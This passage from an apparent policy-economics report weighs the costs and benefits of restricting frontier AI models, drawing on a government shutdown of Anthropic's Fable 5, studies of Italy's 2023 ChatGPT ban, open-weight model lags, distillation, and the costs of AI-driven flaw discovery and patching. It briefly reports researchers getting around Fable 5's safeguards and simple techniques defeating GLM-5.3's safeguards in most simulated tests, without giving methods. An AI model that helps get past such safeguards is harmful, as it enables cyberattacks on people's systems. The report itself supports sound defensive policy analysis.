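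Nobody appears to have published a figure for the output or revenue lost in the shutdown. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its share sale prospectus that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm". Its warning of "material revenue losses" concerned government actions from February, including an order that federal agencies stop using its models. Anthropic probably kept much of the spending of customers who moved to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

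The order also hindered Anthropic's own research, though perhaps less than critics suggested. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American AI companies from using their own companies' best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. But many of those engineers are presumably citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules don't count as foreign.

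### What did the order prevent?

The order followed the Amazon researchers' report on getting around Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". Lutnick also said that officials had spent two weeks analysing the model with the company. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, said that the administration's real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the model.

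The order probably prevented little harm, because weaker models that had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, remained available. The tests covered only this bypass, so they don't rule out that somebody would have found a worse one. But Anthropic has faced that risk since the launch, and it still does.

A shutdown order can be reasonable when officials issue it and become unreasonable as they learn more. Suppose a shutdown costs $100 million, and officials see a 1 per cent chance of someone using a bypass to do $20 billion of extra damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the shutdown is worthwhile. If tests then lead officials to lower their estimate to 0.1 per cent, the expected damage is only $20 million and the shutdown should end. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the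 same flaws. Officials had good reason to check this for themselves, but running a few models on a few known flaws should take only days. The first weekend of the shutdown is therefore easier to defend than the third week, which the government and Anthropic spent partly on a new classifier.

Security experts made a similar case in an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports more than 120 signatories. According to SC Media, the signatories called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also argued that losing access would slow defenders.

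These two arguments are in tension, since good substitutes also reduce what defenders lose. Both can be right if the models differ more on some tasks than on others. Scientific American reports that Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had used Mythos to chain minor bugs together and test whether attackers could exploit them. Weaker models may be poor substitutes for this kind of work, even if they find simple flaws just as well. Hua's study covers ordinary programming, and nobody seems to have measured what security teams lost in those weeks.

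### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-studied shutdown happened three years earlier, when the technology was much weaker. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after addressing them.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared how often about 1,800 programmers in Italy and 6,400 in Austria and France published releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the chance that an Italian programmer published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 2.4 per cent. This is the source of the widely quoted 50 per cent fall in output. The study found no significant difference over the next three working days.

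Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google's index of searches for VPNs, services that can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on its 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that output fell because programmers were busy getting around the ban, and recovered once they had succeeded. Users of Fable 5 could not regain access this way because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere.

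The 50 per cent figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 10 to 90 per cent. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the original paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered over 36,000 programmers for four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output. Programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other requests), but less experienced ones produced more work, and project owners accepted more of it. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. An analysis cited in the paper had found errors in 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions.

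Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that output in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, then recovered. Output fell by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among more experienced programmers.

The longer period explains only part of the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues already found a fall of about 8 per cent in the first week. The studies also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a programmer did any productive work on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each did in a week. People who worked on as many days but did less on each would show a fall only in the second measure. But the difference in measures can't explain why beginners did better in one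 study and worse in the other. The papers also disagree about whether Italians could use rival chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had yet launched in Europe.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that some of the Italian programmers may not have been using ChatGPT. Averaging users with non-users dilutes the effect. If only a quarter of them had used it, a fall of 6.4 per cent across the whole group would mean a fall of about 26 per cent among users. Hua made a similar correction for Fable 5, which raised the estimate from 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points for each pull request that involved the model.

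### Losses that a short shutdown misses

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was shut down. Few companies could have built it into their products or reorganised work around it in that time, and most people went back to what they had used the week before. The same shutdown a year later could have cost far more. After Fable 5 returned, only 27 per cent of the Claude-assisted pull requests in Hua's study named it. This may mean that many users hadn't missed it much, but the share may also have been low because Anthropic limited many subscribers' use of the model for the first week and had just released another new model.

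People can also postpone work during a short interruption and catch up later. Over a longer period, the loss could shrink as they find substitutes, or grow as they miss chances to learn. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italians took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the evidence is weak. Outages are shorter than the ban and rarely affect only one tool. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers doing without language models, mentions a Cloudflare failure in November 2025 that took down ChatGPT along with other services, so a fall in output that day could have had causes other than the loss of ChatGPT.

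Estimates based on a sudden shutdown can also overstate the cost of a planned restriction. A company with three months' notice can test another model before it has to switch, so it avoids much of the disruption that the Italian studies may have measured.

Lost trust takes longer to appear. A research manager at the security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on models that can disappear from the market. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that competitors quickly used the order in their advertising. For example, the Japanese developer Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The Chinese company Z.ai released a new open-weight model the day after the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only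 the timing and marketing of the release.

Even customers who stay with their supplier after a shutdown may pay for a backup. If 1,000 companies each spent $50,000 a year to keep a second supplier ready, the cost would be $50 million a year, whether or not another shutdown came. Difference-in-differences would miss most of this cost. A bank that used Fable 5 and a bank in Frankfurt that never did both learned from the order that they could lose an American model overnight. Both would pay for the same backup, so comparing the changes in their spending would show no effect.

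## How long does a restriction keep working?

Restrictions on AI tend to become less effective over time because other developers build models with the same capabilities, and sooner or later one of them lets anyone download such a model. The value of a restriction therefore depends on its monthly cost, how soon substitutes arrive, and what defenders do before then.

### More buyers at a lower price

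A restriction can weaken even if nobody changes it, as Sytsma explained in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. In Sytsma's framework, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls after one developer demonstrates the capability, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then want the capability than the authorities are prepared to allow. Stopping the rest from acquiring it may eventually cost more than the authorities can sustain.

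Suppose acquiring a capability costs $100 million at first, the cost halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of actors willing to pay it. The government trusts five of these actors and spends $1 million a year to keep each of the others from acquiring the capability.

| Year | Cost of acquiring it | Actors who want it | Actors to keep out | Yearly enforcement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
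| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 5 | $5 million |
| 1 | $50 million | 20 | 15 | $15 million |
| 2 | $25 million | 40 | 35 | $35 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | 80 | 75 | $75 million |
| 4 | $6.25 million | 160 | 155 | $155 million |

With a budget of $50 million a year, enforcement fails in year 3. Export controls that doubled the cost of acquiring the capability would postpone the failure to year 4, because 40 of the 80 actors in year 3 would no longer find the capability worth the price. The controls would gain only one year, however long they stayed in place. If the cost of keeping out each actor also halved every year, the yearly total would never reach $10 million, and the budget would always be enough. It would also be enough if no more than 55 actors in the world wanted the capability at any price.

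Sytsma likewise concludes that export controls and rules on cloud computing gain a limited amount of time, and that enforcement can extend it if its cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. The controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. But Sytsma doubts that such controls can contain a capability permanently, and recommends using the time to build downstream defences. These should focus on the other inputs an attacker needs to cause harm with the capability, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. Synthetic DNA is an obvious candidate in biology.

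Costs have fallen faster in the past than the assumed halving every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a halving about every six months. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost, a halving about every seven months.

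Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest investors can stay ahead. By the time a small group can train a model with some dangerous capability, the leading developers probably have a much better one, which they can use to help defenders detect and stop attacks.

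Larger developers' lead over smaller ones is a limited defence. On some tasks, performance reaches a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful, and smaller developers then catch up. Other capabilities may favour attackers. Pilz and colleagues point out that even with a very good protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

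The performance effect also means that a policy can keep working after attackers gain the capabilities it first delayed. A developer that withholds each new model from the public for six months can keep attackers six months behind for years. But attackers eventually get every capability, so the delay helps only if defences improve as fast as the models do.

Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that actors can use only the models they train themselves. An open-weight release breaks this assumption, because one developer pays for the training and everyone else can download the model for free. The cost of acquiring a capability can then fall in a day from many millions of dollars to the cost of running the model.

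### The lag behind closed models

On general tests, the best open-weight models are three or four months behind the best closed ones. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The difference in scores was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated a lag of about three months from another index, by the firm Artificial Analysis.

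The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated it from GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matching what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier.

Part of the difference may come from a sudden improvement in the closed models' hacking ability. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest increases in this ability it had ever seen, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A jump like that widens the lag between closed and open-weight models until an open-weight model matches it.

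The measured lag also depends on the test. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did only as well as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the first lag is below that range and the second is in the lower part of it.

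Open-weight models also lag less on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on questions like the public ones. If so, the private tests better indicate how the models would do on new problems.

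However, hacking skills do not always spread more slowly than general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. That put it six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity. So three months and seven months are better treated as the ends of a plausible range than as fixed lags for two fields.

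A lag is also the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, so it doesn't predict when open models will match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model 3.4 months older. But Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models would take to gain the other nine points.

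### From matching a score to doing harm

Even a correctly measured lag in test scores doesn't show when harm will start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes three periods: the gap between two models' release dates, the time a particular attacker needs to get an adequate substitute, and the time that attacker needs to carry out an attack. A model might, for instance, be an adequate substitute for Mythos in finding flaws but not in breaking into a network unaided.

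Harm may lag behind test scores because a downloadable model can still be hard to run. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends using at least 64 specialised chips to run it. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the best closed models within a year. Real attackers also have to choose targets and avoid detection, whereas AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

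On the other hand, an open-weight model can do more harm than a closed one with the same score. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and users can often remove its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Open-weight models may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

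Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, say that GLM-5.3 marks the arrival of models that can build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview could. By that account, Project Glasswing's head start lasted about five months, during which defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that the head start had not quite ended. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September, so that lag goes back to March at the latest, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Both accounts could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well.

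Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight release. A foreign intelligence agency might steal a model, buy access through an intermediary, or use *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Distillation costs less than training from scratch, and developers disclosed in February 2026 that rivals had done it through fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, outsiders can't easily measure how much the rivals gained.

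A restriction may therefore delay defenders longer than the most capable attackers. In an illustrative case from *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. If the chance of finding one stays constant over time, as the paper assumes, 61 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Releasing the model at the start would have given access to the rest of both groups, and to nearly all the amateurs, who have hardly any other way to get the capability.

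The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when amateurs could do serious harm with it. If the main threat is a state agency that already has something as good, withholding the model may only deprive defenders of a tool. But the paper's averages are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for any real group of attackers or defenders.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a restriction costs $10 million a month and averts $30 million of harm a month until substitutes arrive. The government keeps it in force for 12 months, so it costs $120 million in total. If substitutes arrive after six months, the restriction averts $180 million of harm, a net gain of $60 million. If they arrive after three months, it averts only $90 million, a net loss of $30 million. It breaks even if they arrive after four months.

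Uncertainty about when substitutes will arrive lowers the expected gain. If they take six months on average but have the same chance of arriving each month until they do, the restriction works for an average of only 5.2 months of the year, and the expected gain falls from 60 to about 36. The average is below six months because early arrivals shorten the protection, but delays past the twelfth month add nothing to the year's total.

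In these examples, much of the cost comes from months when the restriction no longer works. If the government lifted it as soon as substitutes arrived, six months of protection would bring a gain of 120 and three months a gain of 60. Each month of protection costs 10 if the government lifts the restriction on time, 20 if it stays in force for twice as long as it works, and 40 if it stays for four times as long. Analysts estimating the marginal cost of restriction should therefore divide the cost by the months of protection, not the months in force.

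Lifting a restriction at the right time is difficult. Officials may need weeks to confirm that a substitute is good enough, as they did during the June withdrawal of Fable 5. A restriction can also lose its effect gradually, since it may still stop amateurs after it no longer hinders professionals.

The result changes if defenders use the time a restriction gives them. Suppose they can spend 40 on work that permanently cuts the harm from 30 a month to 20. The work takes three months if a restriction holds off attacks, but six if they also have to deal with attacks. The restriction blocks all the harm for three months, then stops working.

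| Policy over 12 months | Remaining harm | Cost of restriction | Cost of defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 360 | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| Restriction all year | 270 | 120 | 0 | 390 |
| Restriction lifted after 3 months | 270 | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Defence only | 300 | 0 | 40 | 340 |
| Defence and restriction all year | 180 | 120 | 40 | 340 |
| Defence and restriction lifted after 3 months | 180 | 30 | 40 | 250 |

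Compared with doing nothing, the year-long restriction produces a loss of 30 on its own and a gain of 20 when defence is added. Defence alone also gains 20, so the restriction adds nothing. The restriction is worth having only if the government lifts it early, which brings the total down to 250. Defence saves 50 with a restriction that ends on time, compared with 20 with no restriction, because defenders finish the work sooner under the restriction.

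This benefit depends on defenders doing something during the delay that they would otherwise have done later. If they would have finished in three months anyway, defence alone would bring the total to 310, and a year-long restriction would make it worse by 30, the same amount as without any defence. An analyst who credits a restriction with every fix defenders made while it was in force will overestimate its value.

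Defenders may also finish too late. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, if the developer never releases the model publicly, the chance that a defender finishes before an attacker finds a substitute is

average time for the attacker ÷ (average time for the attacker + average time for the defender)

If attackers take three months on average to get a substitute and defenders take two years to prepare, the chance that a defender is ready first is 3 in 27, or 11 per cent. Planning a public release after one year hardly lowers that chance, because most attackers have a substitute by then. If attackers take six and a half months, in line with Barry's estimate, the chance would be 87 per cent for a browser maker that needs a month and 21 per cent for a hospital that needs two years. A longer restriction can't raise the hospital's chance above 21 per cent.

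### Enforcement that works only above a threshold

Keeping a restriction working for longer usually takes more enforcement, and the first extra spending may achieve nothing. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can respond to a penalty by redesigning its harmful conduct, so that the regulator has to detect it again. The firm may comply, cause harm until the regulator catches it, or keep redesigning indefinitely. Better monitoring can end the redesigning, but only above a certain level of investment. Below that level, the regulator may detect the conduct more often without reducing the harm.

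A developer trying to stop distillation faces a similar problem. Suppose a fraudulent account earns its operator $200 a day and costs $1,000 to replace. If the developer takes 30 days to find each account, the operator earns $6,000 from it and opens another. If the developer takes 10 days, it bans three times as many accounts, but the operator still earns $2,000 from each and keeps opening new ones. The operator loses money and stops only if the developer finds accounts in under five days.

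This makes the marginal cost of restriction hard to estimate from enforcement data. The developer that went from 30 days to 10 would report three times as many bans without having stopped the copying. Going from 10 days to four might cost about the same and stop it completely. A half-funded restriction can therefore be worse than either a well-funded one or none.

The threshold also rises when evasion gets cheaper. If AI tools let the operator replace an account for $500, the developer has to find accounts in under two and a half days. Jin and colleagues get the same result when the firm in their model uses AI to lower its redesign costs.

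A shortage of staff to review suspicious cases can also limit enforcement. Suppose a detection system flags 1,000 accounts a day, of which 50 are fraudulent, and reviewers can check 100. If they choose at random, they will find about five of the fraudulent accounts. If the system flagged only 100 accounts, including the same 50, they could find all 50. When reviewers are scarce, reducing false positives can therefore improve enforcement more than detecting more cases.

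Enforcement may be harder still if it has to cover other countries' developers. Koonin, a fellow of the Hoover Institution, argues that AI development is fundamentally different from earlier dual-use technologies because compliance is hard to verify (Koonin, 2026). A government can see an enrichment plant in satellite images, but it can't use them to count copies of a model.

### Do controls speed up substitutes?

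Critics argue that controls also reduce how long they work, because they give rivals a reason to build substitutes and customers a reason to buy them. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser call it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead, but they accept that a Mythos-class model whose safeguards failed could give a hostile actor real advantages. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for an end to export controls that miss their aims and have serious unintended costs.

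The usual reply is that a shorter delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose a restriction leads a rival to finish a substitute in six months instead of nine. Attackers still wait six months longer than they would have with no restriction. With the earlier figures, if the government lifts the restriction on time, the gain is still 120, down from 180.

This reply works for a single capability, but one restriction can make later ones wear off sooner. A rival that has hired engineers and found customers because of the first restriction can build the next substitute faster. In the example, each month of protection brings a net gain of 20. If the restriction shortened six later ones by a month each, the loss would be 120, which would cancel the original gain.

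There is little evidence on how much controls speed up rivals. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models attackers who choose how hard to look for a substitute, but it doesn't let them look harder when the restriction gets stricter. The two sides disagree about the size of that response, which probably also depends on the type of control. Withholding a finished model increases demand for substitutes without making them harder to build. Export controls on chips also increase demand, but they make future substitutes more expensive to train, although they can't recall a model that is already public.

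Users who switch to a substitute may also escape monitoring. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access to a model are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. If a restriction leads a criminal to switch from a monitored service to an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer can no longer see what the criminal is doing.

According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), concentrating on keeping advanced models from bad actors may also divert funds and political effort from patching and resilience. In the example with three months of protection, a government that lifted the restriction on time but neglected defence would end the year with a total loss of 300 instead of 250.

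## What does it cost to find and patch software flaws?

A temporary restriction is worth most if defenders use the time to fix flaws, so its value depends partly on how quickly and cheaply they can fix them. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, but the later steps still depend mostly on people, and different people pay for each step.

| Step | What happens | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone searches the code for flaws, often with a model | Whoever runs the search |
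| Verification | An expert reproduces the flaw and rates its severity | The finder, or the software's maintainers if the finder sends unchecked reports |
| Disclosure | The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers | Both |
| Writing the patch | The maintainers change the code and release a new version | A company for its own product, often volunteers for open-source software |
| Testing and installation | Everyone who runs the software checks the new version and installs it | Those users |

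Most published figures for the cost of a flaw cover only discovery, sometimes with a proposed patch.

### Finding flaws and checking them

The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or about $500 each if there were 40. Carlini and colleagues also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. They found several important flaws, and a less serious one that people and automated tests had missed for 16 years. OpenAI's Linux run cost more, at about $1,280 per validated flaw, but also produced patches.

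The flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are mostly memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A tool can confirm such an error automatically by detecting the invalid access. A person may have to judge whether a flaw in a login procedure matters, so that kind of flaw probably costs more to verify.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a competition that tested automated systems on the process up to and including the patch. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 is the average cost of one success of any kind, which could be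 a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a correct verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle linking these.

The seven finalists spent a total of $359,000. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, and they also supplied 11 patches for real flaws. That comes to about $6,600 per patch, more than 40 times the advertised figure. A single team would have spent less per patch, because the seven teams often worked on the same flaws. The $6,600 excludes the pay of the engineers who spent up to two years building the systems.

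*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for model usage. The teams spent only 38 per cent of this, so money for computing was not the main limit. The organisers made the task easier by supplying small programs that fed test inputs to the code. The results date from August 2025, and a similar system would probably do better today.

Project Glasswing provides the best evidence on verification. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Experts, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6 per cent of the flaws they assessed were real, and confirmed 62.4 per cent as high or critical.

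The experts therefore made 1.6 assessments for each serious flaw they confirmed. Anthropic doesn't publish the price of an assessment. If it were $1,000, verification would cost $1,600 for each confirmed serious flaw, probably more than finding the flaw.

The model's severity ratings also looked less reliable as experts checked more of them. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. In the larger May sample, the model had rated all the real flaws as high or critical, but experts confirmed only 69 per cent of them as either.

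### From report to patch

By the same date, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which they had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but had not yet reported them. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, though this is presumably elapsed time rather than working time. At $100 an hour, a patch would cost $1,000 if it took 10 hours of work and $8,000 if it occupied a programmer full time for the two weeks. Anthropic gives no figure for staff hours, so the actual labour cost is unknown and could fall outside this range.

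Companies worked much faster on their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, which then ran on the weaker Opus 4.7, users patched over 2,100 flaws with it. Anthropic says this is because companies can change their own code directly, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a private reporting process. A company also has more reason to hurry, since it bears much of the loss from a break-in. But Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how many companies fixed them, so the figure doesn't show how much faster each programmer worked.

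Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of open-source patches. First, people who find a flaw usually give the software's maintainers 90 days before publishing it, and most of that time remained. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Third, maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, called something about the data "fishy", and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Later counts help to test these explanations. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, which cover flaws of every severity. The latest totals come from Anthropic's (2026) update of the same dashboard on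 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had received the first 1,596 reports more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them, or somewhat more if some were duplicates. Most of the shortfall therefore can't be due to the 90-day window. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports in total, so they weren't simply ignoring them.

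Overload probably explains much of it, but maintainers may also have decided that some flaws weren't worth fixing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that its count of real flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. For example, a flaw may be in code that attackers can't normally reach. The share of real flaws, 94.2 per cent by November, is therefore higher than the share that would lead to a useful patch.

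The dashboard partly addresses Schneier's objection about secrecy. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) and later releases the details so that others can check them against the hash. By November, Anthropic had named dozens of flaws in widely used programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice. These show that its models find real flaws in important software, but not that the thousands of undisclosed findings are of the same quality.

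Some of the findings may also have added little. Garrity wrote *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and noticed that some maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw, perhaps because someone else had found it first. If others would have found and fixed a flaw at about the same time anyway, Anthropic's search for it added almost no protection, whatever it cost.

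AI can both find flaws and write patches, which could reduce the maintainers' workload. In DARPA's competition, the systems submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average. A patch earned points if it stopped the known attacks and left the program working, but a maintainer also has to understand the change and look after it for years. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said AI was still worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

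When reports go out unchecked, maintainers have to verify them. As of May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports had gone out without an outside check, at the maintainers' request, according to Anthropic. Some maintainers may prefer this because they know the code and can judge a report quickly. Others were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and each false one takes time they could have spent on a patch.

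### The patching queue

Suppose experts verify 100 new flaws a month in some program, and its maintainers can patch 40.

| Change | Verified per month | Patched per month | Growth in backlog per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Twice as much discovery | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Twice as much patching | 100 | 80 | 20 |

If nothing changes, 720 verified flaws remain unpatched after a year. Finding flaws more cheaply makes the list longer but adds no protection until the maintainers can patch more.

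The marginal cost of defence also depends on whether verified flaws are waiting to be patched. Suppose it costs $1,500 to find and verify a flaw and $5,000 to patch it. While there is a backlog, fixing one more flaw costs $5,000, and even free discovery would not lower that. Spending another $60,000 a month on programmers would fix 12 more flaws, while spending it on discovery would find 40 more and fix none. Once the maintainers have cleared the backlog and can keep up with new reports, fixing one more flaw means finding it first, so the marginal cost rises to $6,500.

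Finding more flaws can still help maintainers who can patch only 40 a month, provided they patch the worst first. If 10% of flaws are critical, doubling discovery from 100 flaws a month to 200 lets them patch 20 critical flaws instead of 10. This works only if somebody can sort the flaws reliably, so money may be better spent on verification than on further discovery.

In open-source software, too, reports outpaced patches. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The true backlog may be smaller, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic probably missed some patches.

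Suspected flaws also waited to be verified and reported. In June, Garrity calculated that at the pace so far it would take about 2.4 years to send all 23,019 suspected flaws to maintainers. Five months later the list had grown by almost 15,000, while Anthropic had reported only about 3,500 more. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real by then, but Anthropic and the firms had passed on only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates. Anthropic says many others were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

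Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, which a well-staffed project could probably handle. Small projects with one or two volunteers are likely to struggle most, along with popular projects where many other people are also using AI to look for flaws.

Maintainers must work through a queue of reported flaws, but attackers need only one that works, so cheaper discovery helps attackers immediately. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day disclosure period rests on a false assumption that nobody else has found the flaw. If several people with similar models search the same program, an attacker may find a flaw that maintainers know about but have not yet patched.

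A patching queue also reduces the cross-effect of a restriction. If maintainers already have hundreds of verified flaws to fix, losing their discovery tool barely reduces their protection for the moment. But the large firms in Mosk's study apparently had spare capacity, because disclosing more flaws did not slow their fixes. Withholding a flaw-finding model would therefore harm these firms more than it would harm overloaded volunteers, although a model that also writes good patches could help both.

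### Installing fixes before attackers use them

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and installing it can cost far more than writing it. Suppose a maintainer spends 10 hours on a patch and 20,000 organisations each spend an hour testing and installing it. At $100 an hour, writing the patch costs $1,000 and installing it costs $2 million.

Automatic updates remove most of this cost for some products. Firefox, for example, downloads fixes in the background, and the user only has to restart it. Company systems are harder to update. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that staff often have to test patches to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime.

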